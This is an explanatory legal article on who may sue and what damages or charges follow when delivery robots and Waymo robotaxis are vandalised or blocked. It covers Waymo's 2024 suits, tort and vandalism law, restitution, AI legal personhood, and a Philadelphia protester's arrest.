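# Legal standing and damages when AI systems are sabotaged or discriminated against in public

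## Attacks on robots and the legal terms needed

AI systems, meaning software or machines that perceive, decide and act with some independence, now do much of their work among strangers. Driverless taxis carry passengers in traffic, and small wheeled delivery robots take restaurant meals along pavements. AI agents carry out tasks on their own, such as booking and buying things online for their users. Some people damage these systems and others refuse to deal with them. Either act can lead to a dispute about who may sue, over which wrong, and for how much money. American courts start by treating the machine as property, so its owner sues. Whether the machine itself could ever have a claim is far more contested, and explaining why requires some legal terms.

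### The attacks of 2026

The worst attacks have been on delivery robots. *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by The Business Times, describes a crowd in Los Angeles that surrounded and pounded a robot, and a man in Miami who tried to throw one off a bridge. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves toppling a robot and slamming it on the pavement. Their video, captioned "Protecting the world from AI", drew nearly 2.5 million views.

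Philadelphia got its first Uber Eats robots, made by Avride, in March 2026. Within weeks, one pedestrian had sat on a robot during a delivery and someone else had written "DESTROY ME PLZ" on it. A karaoke trolley's security cameras recorded another passer-by kicking a robot over late one Saturday night, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026). The police were not investigating the incidents, but they confirmed that vandals could be charged with criminal mischief or a lesser code violation, depending on the damage and the circumstances.

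Dan Ives, a technology analyst at the investment bank Yorkville Ives, told the New York Times that roughly 5,000 robots deliver across the United States, mostly without incident, and that he expects 8,000 within three years. His estimate fits what is known about individual fleets. In *The rise of delivery robots is sparking vandalism, protests, and debate*, Jacobs puts Serve Robotics at about 2,000 robots and its rivals Starship and Coco in the low thousands. Starship also runs robots in Europe.

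The number of attacks is much harder to establish. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, told Semafor that trouble arose in less than 1% of 100,000 trips (*Robot companies contend with human mischief*, 2026), so the number of incidents could be anything below 1,000. He has also said that 99.8% of scheduled deliveries finish successfully, but a robot that is kicked over can still finish its delivery if someone sets it upright. Both figures come from Serve, whose business depends partly on people liking its robots.

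Police records of these attacks are incomplete because officers learn of an attack only if somebody reports it, as a spokesperson for the Philadelphia department told the New York Times. Operators seldom report attacks. Kashani told Semafor that Serve doesn't call the police or try to identify the attacker unless the situation is dangerous, and that its cleaners remove graffiti overnight "unless it looks cool". Coco fits its robots with an alarm. Executives at both companies said the damage was too rare to be a notable cost. As a result, there are few arrests and few statistics, and in most cases nobody knows whom to sue.

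When the operator does report an attack, police may identify suspects. In Hollister, California, the company Daxbot told police that people had attacked the robots it was using to survey pavements for the city. One man is accused of knocking a robot on its side. Another is accused of striking two of them and pouring a liquid, apparently beer, while a robot recorded him. CBS News' *California pair accused of hitting, pouring beer on robots analyzing sidewalks* reports that officers arrested two men days later on unrelated grounds and then identified them as the suspects.

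### One smashed robot, four questions

Suppose a man walking home in Los Angeles kicks over a delivery robot and stamps on it until it is beyond repair. The robot belongs to the company that operates it, and it was carrying a $30 dinner from a restaurant to a customer who ordered through an app. A friend films the attack and posts the video.

People who argue about such a case tend to confuse four questions: whether anyone suffered a legal injury, who may go to court over it, which wrong the man committed, and how much that wrong is worth in damages. Answering one does not necessarily settle the others.

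### Was anyone injured?

To have standing to sue, a plaintiff must have suffered an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The company operating the robot easily meets this test because it has lost a machine. The restaurant has to cook the dinner again, but it may soon be reimbursed. In 2023 the manager of a Hollywood café told a local television station that the café got its money back when robots were robbed or vandalized, and Interesting Engineering's *Food delivery robots are being robbed in the US* says the robot company pays. Under such an arrangement, the operator bears most of the loss and has most of the reason to sue.

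Sympathy for a robot does not give a person standing to sue. Jag Gonzalez, a 28-year-old in Los Angeles, told the New York Times that he set a fallen robot back on its wheels, then found a man kicking it three hours later and tried to stop him. Even if the attack upset Gonzalez, he had suffered no loss that a court could remedy.

Courts count the damage to the robot in the example as its owner's loss, even though in everyday speech the robot is what got hurt.

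### Who may appear in court?

Capacity to sue is the legal ability to appear in court as a party. Even lawyers confuse it with standing, and the Supreme Court of Texas' 2005 decision in *Austin Nursing Center, Inc. v. Lovato* helps distinguish the two. Margarita Torres Wilson, aged 92, allegedly developed pressure ulcers in a nursing home in 1998 and died that August. Her daughter sued on behalf of the estate in January 2000, describing herself as its personal representative. No court appointed her to that role until May 2002, after the deadline for suing had passed. The nursing home argued that she had lacked standing when she filed and that nothing could fix the defect.

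The court disagreed. The injury was the mother's, and the claim for it passed to her estate, so the estate had standing throughout. The daughter had lacked capacity, which her later appointment cured. The judges gave two more examples of people who can have standing but lack capacity. Children, and adults who cannot manage their own affairs, may have suffered a legal injury, but a guardian or a "next friend" (someone who conducts the case for them) has to bring the case.

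A court could not enable a robot to sue merely by appointing a guardian to speak for it. A guardian supplies capacity, the means of enforcing rights that the person represented, such as a child, already has. A robot has no claim of its own for a guardian to bring. To have one, it would first need to be a legal person, which is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties, such as a human being or a company.

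In the Texas opinion, the judges noted that an estate is not a legal entity and cannot sue in its own name, yet it had standing. So the lack of ordinary legal status does not always rule out an injury. But the estate's claim began as a human being's claim, and a robot has no such predecessor.

A law that happens to protect a robot also does not show that the robot holds a right. One test is who can give up the protection. The operating company can forgive the man, settle with him for a token sum, invite him to smash the robot for an advertisement, or have the robot crushed. In none of these cases does anyone still have a complaint on the robot's behalf, as one would expect if the right belonged to the owner.

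### Which wrong?

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured party can claim money. The torts that fit the smashed robot concern chattels, or movable property. Trespass to chattels is intentional interference that harms the thing or deprives its possessor of its use. Conversion is interference so serious that the wrongdoer must pay the thing's full value. Destroying a robot by stamping on it is conversion. Tipping it over may be neither tort if it suffers no damage and rolls on a minute later. Kashani says that Serve's robots are "built to handle being kicked over", which weakens a lawsuit over tipping one.

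The same act can also be a crime, which is prosecuted separately from any civil case. In a civil case, the owner sues, chooses whether to settle, and must show that its account is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the owner is a victim and perhaps a witness. The robot would not be a party, so nobody needs to decide whether it can appear in court. California's vandalism statute, section 594 of the Penal Code, allows a misdemeanour or felony charge depending on the damage and the suspect's record, according to International Business Times' *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo*, which describes a man who tore parts off a driverless taxi in East Hollywood. An owner can also sue, as the taxi company Waymo has done in San Francisco. Police may get involved even when nothing is damaged. Officers in Philadelphia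 cited a retired professor for disorderly conduct after she stood in a robot's way, according to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*.

If a café manager turns away a robot collecting an order but nobody touches it, tort law has little to offer, and the more obvious complaint is discrimination. A café is a public accommodation, a business or facility open to the public that discrimination law forbids from excluding people on certain grounds. Those grounds, such as race or disability, are called protected characteristics. Being a machine is not one of them, and the law applies to the exclusion of people. If a customer relies on a robotic aid because of a disability and the café turns them both away, she may have a claim. That claim would belong to her even if the manager objected only to the aid.

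### What is it worth?

Compensatory damages cover the owner's loss. The Avride robots in Philadelphia cost about $10,000 each, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. That is a fair guide to the most the robot in the invented case could be worth, since a court would normally value it as it was before the attack, not as new. If the robot can be repaired, the owner can claim the repair bill and perhaps the earnings lost in the meantime. Those earnings would be modest, given that Serve's entire business took in $2.7 million last year and lost more than $100 million. A company that hires a lawyer to recover a few thousand dollars from a man who may be unable to pay is probably not suing for the money.

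Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish and deter. American states that allow them generally require malice or something close to it, and English courts award them much more rarely. The caption on the friend's video, about protecting the world from AI, would help the operator show that the man meant to destroy the machine and didn't just stumble into it drunk. Any punitive award would still go to the operator.

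Restitution here means money that a criminal court orders an offender to pay the victim. It saves the owner a separate lawsuit, but it depends on a conviction, and the owner cannot collect twice for the same loss.

### Property now, and persons that are not human

Michalski (2018), in *How to Sue a Robot*, states that under present law robots are property and have no legal status that would let them sue or be sued. A person hurt by a robot therefore sues the company. In July, Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, reported on one such suit, in which a woman alleges that a delivery robot struck her repeatedly.

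This rule should not rest on the fact that robots are not human, because companies are not human either. Michalski, a law professor, uses companies to show how a legal status can grow. American federal courts may hear certain disputes because the two sides are citizens of different states. In 1809 the Supreme Court held that a corporation was "certainly not a citizen", so judges looked at the citizenship of its members instead. As late as 1840 every member had to come from a different state than the opponent, so a single shareholder from the opponent's state could keep a company out of federal court. In 1844 the Court began treating a corporation as an artificial person belonging to the state that created it. Nobody had discovered anything new about what companies are, but the Court no longer tied them to their owners for this purpose.

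Maritime law lets a claimant sue a ship itself, have court officers seize it, and take payment from its sale. But when someone damages a ship, its owner sues. The law treats the ship as a defendant for the convenience of claimants and doesn't give it any rights. Michalski concludes that none of the existing models fits robots and proposes that courts develop a new "in robotam" jurisdiction for them, borrowing selectively from several models.

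Much of the official interest in legal personality for AI also starts from harm that AI systems cause. In *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission of England and Wales attributed many legal difficulties partly to AI's lack of legal personality, and it raised granting AI "some form" of personality as a potentially radical option. It did not propose doing so, and it doubted that the systems of the time were advanced enough to warrant it. It also observed, in a passage quoted in Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, that different kinds of legal person can hold different bundles of rights and obligations. A legislature could therefore make an AI system liable for the damage it causes while leaving it, like a ship, with no claim against someone who smashes it.

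## Waymo's lawsuits and the prosecutions in San Francisco

In July 2024, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, brought two civil suits against alleged vandals in San Francisco. One was over slashed tyres and the other over an alleged ramming, and Waymo asked for about $271,000 in total. Jalopnik's *Waymo Is Suing 2 Alleged Vandals For Over $270,000 In Damages* reports that these were the company's first such suits. Prosecutors also charged the defendant in the tyre suit over the same tyres, and they have since charged others over attacks on Waymo's cars. The civil and criminal cases rest on much the same evidence and partly concern the same money.

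### The two suits of July 2024

Waymo accused Ronaile Burton of slashing the tyres of at least 19 cars between 24 and 26 June 2024. It claimed $21,898.76 in compensatory damages and $66,000 in punitive damages. The company told the press that some of the cars had passengers aboard. Waymo also asked for a restraining order, arguing that without one people would think it "cannot protect its passengers". The court refused, for reasons Futurism describes as unclear. Burton pleaded not guilty to criminal charges over the same events. KQED quoted her public defender as calling her "someone in need of help and not jail".

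The other defendant, Konstantine Nikka-Sher Piterman, was driving a Tesla Model 3 that hit a Waymo car from behind on 19 March 2024. Waymo claims he did it on purpose. Dodds reports in *Waymo sues alleged vandals who attacked its San Francisco robotaxis* that the company accuses Piterman of driving through a stop sign, accelerating into the back of the car, ramming it again as it tried to pull over, and threatening the Waymo representative who came to deal with the crash. Waymo asked for $45,795 in compensation and $137,000 in punitive damages.

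Piterman seems to have told a different story online. Wired found a post from the day of the crash on an account that purports to be his. The writer complained that the Waymo had slammed on its brakes in an intersection, but left the two carmakers to work out who was at fault. If a jury believed that version, the case would be an ordinary traffic dispute, and Waymo might bear some of the blame.

The complaint quotes another post, in which Piterman allegedly told Elon Musk that a Waymo "just rekt me" (wrecked him) and asked for a job. Waymo claims that the post was defamatory and wants him to delete it. *Waymo sues California Tesla driver for hitting driverless car in San Francisco* (Yuan, 2024) also describes the suit as covering both the damage and the post. Defamation law protects the company's reputation rather than its property in the car, so Waymo would have to show that the post made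 a false statement of fact and tended to hurt its business. Waymo acknowledges that the post had 352 views. It seems unlikely that many customers stayed away because of it, and a court might take it for a joke.

Neither defendant had responded to the suits when Dodds wrote. No later report of a judgment, settlement or dismissal has turned up in either case, so Waymo's claims remain allegations.

The suits make more sense as a warning than as a way to raise money. Burton was in jail, and a public defender was representing her in the criminal case, which usually means that a defendant cannot afford a lawyer. Piterman may well have had car insurance, since California requires it. But under section 533 of the state's Insurance Code, an insurer does not have to pay for a loss that its customer caused wilfully. By accusing Piterman of ramming the car on purpose, Waymo gained a claim to punitive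 damages and put the insurer's money at risk. (A plaintiff can hedge by pleading carelessness as an alternative.)

### What Waymo would have to prove

The obvious causes of action for the damage to the cars are trespass to chattels and conversion. Press accounts of the complaints mention only defamation, so it is unclear which of the two Waymo chose.

In California, a plaintiff suing for trespass to chattels must prove that it owned or had a right to possess the personal property, that the defendant intentionally interfered with the property without the plaintiff's consent, and that the interference caused harm. Conversion also requires ownership or a right to possession, and a lack of consent, but the interference must be substantial, such as taking the property, destroying it or refusing to return it. The court then in effect makes the defendant buy the property. For both torts, the defendant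 need only have meant to do the act, so a man who burns a car because he thinks its owner abandoned it still has to pay for it.

Slashing a car's tyres meets every element of trespass to chattels. Waymo had possession of the cars, which would be enough even if a leasing company held title. Slashing tyres on 19 cars is clearly intentional, the owner did not consent, and a car with a flat tyre cannot carry passengers. Conversion fits less well, because the car can return to service once it has new tyres. A lawyer could argue that each ruined tyre is a separate chattel, but this would hardly change the damages, since a tyre's value is close to the cost of replacing it.

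Burning a car is a clear case of conversion. On 10 February 2024, a crowd surrounded an empty Waymo in San Francisco's Chinatown, smashed its windows and covered it in graffiti. Someone lit a firework inside, and the car burned. Police put the crowd at 10 to 15 people, according to KTVU's *Waymo vandalism in San Francisco Chinatown pinned on teen, charges forthcoming*. When people act together to destroy something, each is liable for the whole loss, even one who only sprayed paint on a door, and the owner can collect from whichever of them it finds.

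Police identified one suspect, a 14-year-old boy. Under section 1714.1 of California's Civil Code, a parent with custody is liable for a child's wilful damage, but only up to a cap that started at $25,000 and has risen with inflation. The cap is far less than the price of a robotaxi. As of a 2024 Jalopnik article, Waymo had not sued anyone over the fire. California allows three years to sue over damaged property, so the company has until February 2027.

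A thief can be liable for conversion without damaging the car. In 2025, Los Angeles police detained a man who had allegedly tried to get behind the wheel of a Waymo and drive off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pulls over, calls cops on juvenile riders who had 'ghost gun'* (2026). If he had driven it away and kept it, he would owe its full value. A failed attempt is at most trespass to chattels, and only if it kept the car out of service long enough to cause a loss.

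### Can a traffic cone be a trespass?

In 2023, traffic safety activists in San Francisco disabled many robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. KQED called one such episode "largely non-destructive". The car is as good as before once someone removes the cone, so it isn't obvious that the owner was harmed.

In the leading California case, Intel sued a former employee, Ken Hamidi, for trespass to chattels, the chattels being its computers. Hamidi had sent six mass emails criticizing the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff over nearly two years. Intel complained about the time its staff had spent reading the messages and trying to block them. The emails had not damaged the computers or slowed them down.

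The California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 for Hamidi in *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi* (2003). The majority held that an electronic message is not a trespass to chattels if it neither damages the receiving computer system nor impairs how it works, and that lost staff time was not an injury to the computers. The majority also relied on an older rule that losing the use of a chattel counts only if the loss lasts long enough to estimate the resulting harm.

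A cone that stops a taxi harms the owner more than Hamidi's emails harmed Intel, whose computers kept working. The cone can therefore be a trespass, depending on how long it stays there. If a passer-by removes it after 30 seconds, nobody could estimate a loss. If it strands the car for an hour on a Friday evening, Waymo can claim an hour's income based on what its cars were earning at the time. That claim would be very small, and Waymo would probably spend more on finding the protester.

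Landowners can more easily recover damages for a harmless trespass. In *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* (1997), a company had hauled a mobile home across an elderly couple's snow-covered field after they refused permission. It did no damage. The jury awarded $1 in nominal damages, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld $100,000 in punitive damages. In California, a robotaxi's owner could not get the same result for a harmless touch, because trespass to chattels requires harm.

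English law is probably more favourable to the owner on this point. Under the Torts (Interference with Goods) Act 1977, trespass to goods and conversion both count as "wrongful interference with goods", but the tests for each still come mostly from the courts. Lawyers generally assume that trespass to goods needs no proof of damage, although the authority is thin. A wheel clamp is the closest comparison with the cone, because it also stops a car without harming it. In *Vine v Waltham Forest* (2000), the Court of Appeal treated clamping as a trespass unless the motorist had consented to the risk. Conversion requires more than trespass does. In *Fouldes v Willoughby* (1841), a ferry manager who led a passenger's horses off the boat had not converted them, because he was not claiming any right over them. An activist who puts a cone on a taxi is in a similar position. Even if the owner won in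 England, the damages might be only nominal.

### Counting the owner's loss

Waymo's compensatory claim against Burton averages about $1,153 a car across 19 cars. The press reports give no breakdown, but new tyres, a tow and some time off the road could plausibly add up to that.

For damaged personal property, California courts generally award the cost of repair or the loss in value, whichever is less. If the repaired car is still worth less than before the attack, the owner can also claim the difference, as long as the total does not exceed the car's value before the attack.

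A destroyed robotaxi is hard to value because there is no ordinary second-hand market for robotaxis. During protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025, people damaged at least six Waymo cars and burned some of them completely. *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests* (Mathews, 2025) cites analysts who put the cost of each car, with its sensors, at $150,000 to $200,000. Waymo declined to give its own estimate. If all six cars were total losses, replacing them would cost $900,000 to $1.2 million at those prices. A court would reduce that figure for age and wear.

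An owner can also claim for loss of use, measured as either the profit the car would have earned while it was off the road or the reasonable cost of renting a substitute. The lost profit is less than the lost fares, because the owner saves on electricity and cleaning while the car is parked. An owner that had idle spare cars may have lost very little. Since *Reynolds v. Bank of America* (1959), a case about an aeroplane, California plaintiffs have been able to claim loss of use even for property beyond repair, for the time they reasonably need to replace it.

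Some losses are hard to attribute to one defendant. Waymo stopped serving downtown Los Angeles during the protests and presumably lost fares. But it withdrew because of the unrest as a whole, so someone who broke one windscreen could argue that the company would have withdrawn anyway.

Loss of data is hard to prove. If a car had already uploaded its recordings, the owner has lost only hardware. If the only copy burned, the owner could claim the reasonable cost of collecting the data again, provided it can show what was there. Damage to reputation is even harder to prove. Waymo told the court in Burton's case that passengers would lose confidence in it, but to recover money for this, it would need evidence such as a drop in bookings that it could trace solely to the slashed tyres.

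Sentimental value rarely adds to damages. Courts prefer market prices because they can check them, whereas they have only the owner's word for sentimental value. California makes an exception in section 3355 of its Civil Code, which lets a court award the "peculiar value" that a thing had for its owner if the wrongdoer acted wilfully or knew about that value beforehand. In *Kimes v. Grosser* (2011), a California appeal court also let the owner of a cat that someone had shot with a pellet gun seek its reasonable veterinary costs, although the cat had almost no market value. The owner of a much-loved household robot might use that case to claim a repair bill above the robot's price. A taxi company would struggle to claim sentimental value for its fleet, and passengers who are fond of the cars do not own them.

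A claim for the hypothetical delivery robot that a man stamped on in Los Angeles would be much smaller than one for a burnt taxi. The figures below are only a rough guide because they combine the $10,000 price of Avride's robots in Philadelphia with the $2.7 million annual revenue of its rival Serve.

| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | $7,500 | $10,000 new, less an assumed quarter for wear |
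| Two weeks' lost income | $104 | Serve's revenue spread over an assumed average of 1,000 robots, or $7.40 a day each |
| Collecting the wreck | $200 | Assumed |
| The customer's dinner | $30 | Assuming the operator reimburses the restaurant |
| Compensatory damages | $7,834 | Sum of the above |
| Punitive damages | $23,502 | Three times compensation, as in Waymo's suits |

Serve now has about 2,000 robots, but the estimate uses 1,000 because a growing fleet is smaller on average over the year. Even with 500 robots, lost income would be barely more than $200, so nearly all of the compensation is for the machine.

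The whole claim is $31,336, but the operator can count on recovering only the $7,834, and perhaps not even that. A company can claim no more than $6,250 in California's small-claims courts, so it would have to give up part of its loss or go to an ordinary court, where it needs a lawyer. Each side normally pays its own legal fees, which could easily exceed the cost of the robot.

### When can Waymo ask for triple?

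Waymo asked for punitive damages of 3.01 times its compensatory claim in Burton's case and 2.99 times in Piterman's. The two cases have little in common, so its lawyers probably chose a multiple of three first and then rounded the sums.

To get punitive damages in California, a plaintiff has to prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, which is a higher standard than the usual civil one. Under section 3294 of the Civil Code, a defendant acts with malice if he intends to injure the plaintiff, or if he behaves despicably and consciously disregards other people's rights or safety.

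If Waymo can prove that Burton went from car to car with a knife, that would be strong evidence of intent to do damage. The presence of passengers would also support an argument about safety. How much Waymo can recover from Piterman depends on whether the crash was deliberate. If he merely braked too late, he might owe the whole $45,795 but none of the $137,000.

Punitive damages also depend on the defendant's finances. In *Adams v. Murakami* (1991), the California Supreme Court required plaintiffs seeking punitive damages to produce evidence of what the defendant can afford, because the award should punish the defendant without ruining them. A plaintiff who sues someone with no money may be awarded full compensation that they can't collect, and very little in punitive damages.

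The federal constitution limits the ratio of punitive damages to compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court threw out a punitive award of $145 million added to $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. The California Supreme Court applied this in *Simon v. San Paolo U.S. Holding* (2005), cutting a punitive award from $1.7 million to $50,000, ten times the plaintiff's $5,000 loss. Ten times Waymo's claim against Burton would be about $219,000. The company asked for less than a third of that, so its demand is unlikely to fail on constitutional grounds.

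A claim like this would almost certainly fail in England. Since *Rookes v Barnard* (1964), English courts have reserved punitive damages, which they call exemplary, mainly for oppressive acts by officials and for wrongs the defendant expected to profit from even after paying compensation. Attacking a robot out of hatred for robots fits neither category.

### The prosecutions

On 26 June 2024, Waymo reported that someone had slashed the tyres of 20 of its cars. San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Makes Arrest in Serial Vandalism Case Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists incidents across the city from 6.37 p.m. on 24 June to 1.19 a.m. on 26 June. Investigators linked all of them to one suspect in an overdue rental car.

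Officers found Burton in the car. Police allege that Burton slashed its tyres and those of the tow truck that had come to collect it, broke windows on both, and then vandalized five occupied vehicles on the waterfront. The damage to these other vehicles makes it harder to call this a campaign against driverless cars, and Burton's motive remains unknown. Officers arrested Burton over those seven vehicles and three of Waymo's. KQED reported that she left custody two days later without having to post bail, and that police arrested her again on 3 July over 17 more slashings. With the first three Waymo vehicles, that makes the 20 that Waymo reported.

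San Francisco District Attorney (2024) announced 17 counts of vandalism and linked them to a separate case over a convoy of three Waymos. The cars' cameras recorded every incident. A judge ordered the defendant, Burton, held without bail. No report of a verdict or plea deal has been found.

Prosecutors allege more than $400 of damage in each of the 17 counts. Under section 594 of the Penal Code, vandalism that causes at least $400 of damage can be a felony, with up to three years in custody. Below $400 it is a misdemeanour, with a maximum of one year. Waymo's average of $1,153 a car is nearly three times the threshold, but prosecutors can't use an average to prove the damage to a particular car, so they need the repair bills, as Waymo's civil lawyers do. The threshold is easier to reach on a robotaxi than on most cars, because breaking a roof sensor can be enough to make a minor act of vandalism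 a felony.

In August 2025, prosecutors charged Walker Reed Quinn over four incidents described in the San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025). On 4 July he allegedly dived onto a Waymo's bonnet and put a traffic cone on its sensors. On 29 July he allegedly damaged the tyres and mirror of one Waymo and, less than half an hour later, the top sensor and windscreen wiper of another. On 11 August he allegedly stamped on a Waymo's windscreen until it caved in, while a passenger was inside. SFist (2025) reported that the passenger eventually got out and walked away.

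SFist described all four charges as felonies, but the District Attorney listed three counts of damage above $400 and one of damage below $400 by a person with earlier vandalism convictions. Prosecutors did not say publicly which count goes with which incident. The count below $400 probably concerns the cone, the only incident in which their account mentions no damage. If the cone left no mark, that count could be hard to prove, because vandalism requires someone to deface, damage or destroy property. The defendant could then make an argument similar to Hamidi's in a criminal case.

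Prosecutors also alleged that Quinn was on release in other felony cases at the time, including one over damage to a Waymo. Under section 12022.1 of the Penal Code, this can add two years to a felony sentence, the same length as some felony vandalism sentences. No report of the case's outcome has turned up.

Less is publicly known about the prosecution over the Chinatown fire. Police searched the 14-year-old's home on 27 March 2024 and seized what they called evidence of the vandalism, and prosecutors filed charges. KTVU found no sign of other arrests, although at least ten people had taken part. California keeps most juvenile cases confidential, so the public may never learn the result.

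Arrests continued in July 2026, when Los Angeles police booked a 39-year-old man on suspicion of vandalism. He had climbed onto a Waymo in East Hollywood and pulled pieces off its lidar, the laser sensor that maps the car's surroundings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shirtless man arrested after police say he climbed, vandalized a Waymo* (2026). No report of a charge has turned up.

### Who controls the video?

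Waymo's latest Jaguars carry 29 cameras, but this doesn't ensure that attackers end up in court, because Waymo holds the footage and has a say in who sees it. One night in May 2026, two people attacked a Waymo in San Francisco's Marina district with Sherman Watson in the front passenger seat. He was stuck for about ten minutes as they shattered the windscreen, and he thought his life was in danger. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo refused to give Watson the video because he had shown no proper legal justification. Police had recorded the attack only as "malicious mischief" and reportedly could not seek a warrant unless Waymo wanted to press charges.

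That last part is doubtful as a statement of law. A California judge can issue a search warrant if there is probable cause to believe it will turn up evidence of a crime, even if the owner of the damaged property doesn't want a prosecution. More likely, the police prefer not to pursue property damage when the owner shows no interest. Watson could also sue the vandals himself for assault because they frightened him, and the tort of assault requires no physical contact. California lets a plaintiff sue people whose names he does not yet know and then subpoena a third party, here Waymo, for evidence that would identify them.

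Even when police investigate, the evidence may be gone by the time they request it. In January 2026, a burglar robbed a San Francisco yoga studio and fled in a Waymo. Jacobs reports in *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car* that by the time police filed a warrant in April, the company no longer had the interior video and had blurred the faces in the exterior footage to protect privacy. The account used to order the ride did not lead them to the burglar, and nearly six months after the burglary, police had not publicly named a suspect.

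Waymo can also act quickly when it chooses to. The Los Angeles Times reported that in September 2026 the company pulled over one of its own cars in San Francisco and called emergency services after detecting a firearm on board. Officers found a loaded rifle and arrested two teenage passengers. A vandal's chance of ending up in court therefore depends partly on how willing the vehicle's owner is to pursue the case.

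### Restitution and the civil award

In California, a court that convicts someone must order full restitution for the victim's economic losses, and a company counts as a victim. International Business Times mentions repair costs as an example, but the order can also cover lost profits. The court can't reduce the amount on the grounds of the defendant's poverty, and the victim can enforce the order like a civil judgment.

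In an unrelated case, two men with police certifications pleaded guilty to felony vandalism and received two years' probation, 100 hours of community service and an order to pay restitution, according to the Los Angeles County District Attorney. Someone who damages a robotaxi could receive a similar sentence.

Restitution and civil damages overlap. Suppose Burton were convicted on all 17 counts and each car had cost the average of $1,153 to repair. The court would order about $19,600 in restitution. If Waymo then won its civil suit over 19 cars, the court would subtract any restitution Waymo had received from the $21,898.76 in compensatory damages, leaving about $2,300 for the other two cars. The $66,000 in punitive damages would be unaffected, because restitution only compensates for losses. Once prosecutors have charged someone, a civil suit mainly adds the possibility of punitive damages.

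The $400 threshold also affects the civil case. Defendants often plead no contest, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. Under section 1016 of the Penal Code, the victim can use that plea against them in a civil suit only if the crime was punishable as a felony. The owner's lawsuit can therefore be much easier to win if the damage reaches $400.

### Offences aimed at interference

Prosecutors charged Burton and Quinn under the same vandalism statute that covers a broken shop window. None of the cases above involved an offence specific to attacks on automated vehicles or delivery robots.

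Older laws on ordinary vehicles cover some interference with robotaxis. California's Vehicle Code makes it a crime to tamper wilfully with a vehicle without the owner's consent (section 10852), or to climb onto one in order to commit malicious mischief (section 10853). Prosecutors can therefore charge someone who jumps on a robotaxi even if they can't prove any damage. Putting a cone on a sensor may count as tampering, but it is less clear that putting one on the bonnet does. Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988 contains similar offences. Section 25 covers people who get onto a motor vehicle on a road, or tamper with its mechanism, without lawful authority or reasonable cause. Section 22A covers interference with a vehicle where the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person.

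Arson can bring far heavier penalties. A man who set fire to a Tesla car and a Tesla dealership in Mesa, Arizona, in April 2025 pleaded guilty to federal charges and received the mandatory minimum of five years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). The judge left restitution to a later hearing. Federal arson law covers vehicles used in interstate commerce, so prosecutors could probably bring the same charge for burning a robotaxi, whether or not it had a driver.

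A special offence for damaging robots would therefore mostly raise the penalty for an existing crime. It would change more for people who obstruct a machine without harming it. Waymo claims that one Santa Monica resident blocked entrances to its facilities, vandalized cars and harassed staff, leading to 53 police reports. It also blames the resident for about 15% of the congestion incidents reported there, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. Waymo made these allegations in a lawsuit against the city, which wants to stop the company's overnight operations. No outcome of the case was found. Vandalism law covers the damaged cars, but prosecutors would need a different offence for the blocked entrances, as they would for a pedestrian who stands in a delivery robot's way.

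## The Philadelphia arrest and robots classed as pedestrians

On 14 October 2026, Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired communications professor, came across an Uber Eats delivery robot in the centre of Philadelphia and stood in front of it. Police told Hunt (2026), a PhillyVoice reporter, that they were responding to a report of "criminal mischief involving a robot" and that a woman ignored "multiple commands" to move. Officers handcuffed Marvin, put her in a squad car and cited her for disorderly conduct.

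Marvin had been blocking the robots since they arrived in March, usually for 10 or 15 minutes at a time, moving whenever the robot moved. She objects that they take work from low-paid couriers, endanger people on the pavement and film everyone they pass. She says she never blocks human pedestrians. "I wasn't impeding any persons. I was impeding a machine," she told CNN, whose report appears in HeadTopics' *The Arrested Woman Who Won't Let The Robots Pass*. She suspects someone in the crowd called the police.

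She plans to contest the citation. In late November she was still waiting for a hearing date, according to HeadTopics' *Carolyn Marvin*, an Italian account of her protest. Libero's *Ha 78 anni e sfida i robot per le strade* reports that she has since stopped another robot on Walnut Street, with the Guardian present. The robot tried to go around her and then went idle.

### Was it disorderly conduct?

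Marvin, who used to teach a course on freedom of expression, says that the First Amendment protects her protest. She may not need that defence, because section 5503 of Pennsylvania's Crimes Code limits disorderly conduct to fighting or tumultuous behaviour, unreasonable noise, obscenity, or creating a "hazardous or physically offensive condition" that serves no legitimate purpose. The offender must also intend to cause public inconvenience, annoyance or alarm, or recklessly risk causing it.

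Prosecutors could probably show inconvenience. But a woman standing still with her shopping is not fighting, noisy or obscene, so they would have to argue that the stalled robot, or the crowd around it, was a hazard. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court has discouraged stretching the offence. In *Commonwealth v. Hock* (1999), it held that police had no grounds to arrest a woman for disorderly conduct because she swore at an officer, and it warned against treating the offence as a catch-all for annoying behaviour. (Press reports do not name the law on the citation, and a city ordinance might use different words.)

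The state's offence of obstructing a public passage, section 5507, seems to fit better, but Marvin had a fair answer to that charge too if people could walk past her. The offence requires the person to make a pavement impossible to pass without unreasonable inconvenience or hazard. It becomes more serious if they persist after an officer's warning, as Marvin did.

If the court reaches the First Amendment, Marvin will have difficulty because she was physically stopping something as well as expressing a view. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which concerned a man who burned his draft card, the government can restrict expressive conduct to serve an important interest unrelated to the message, such as keeping pavements clear. The restriction must go no further than that interest requires.

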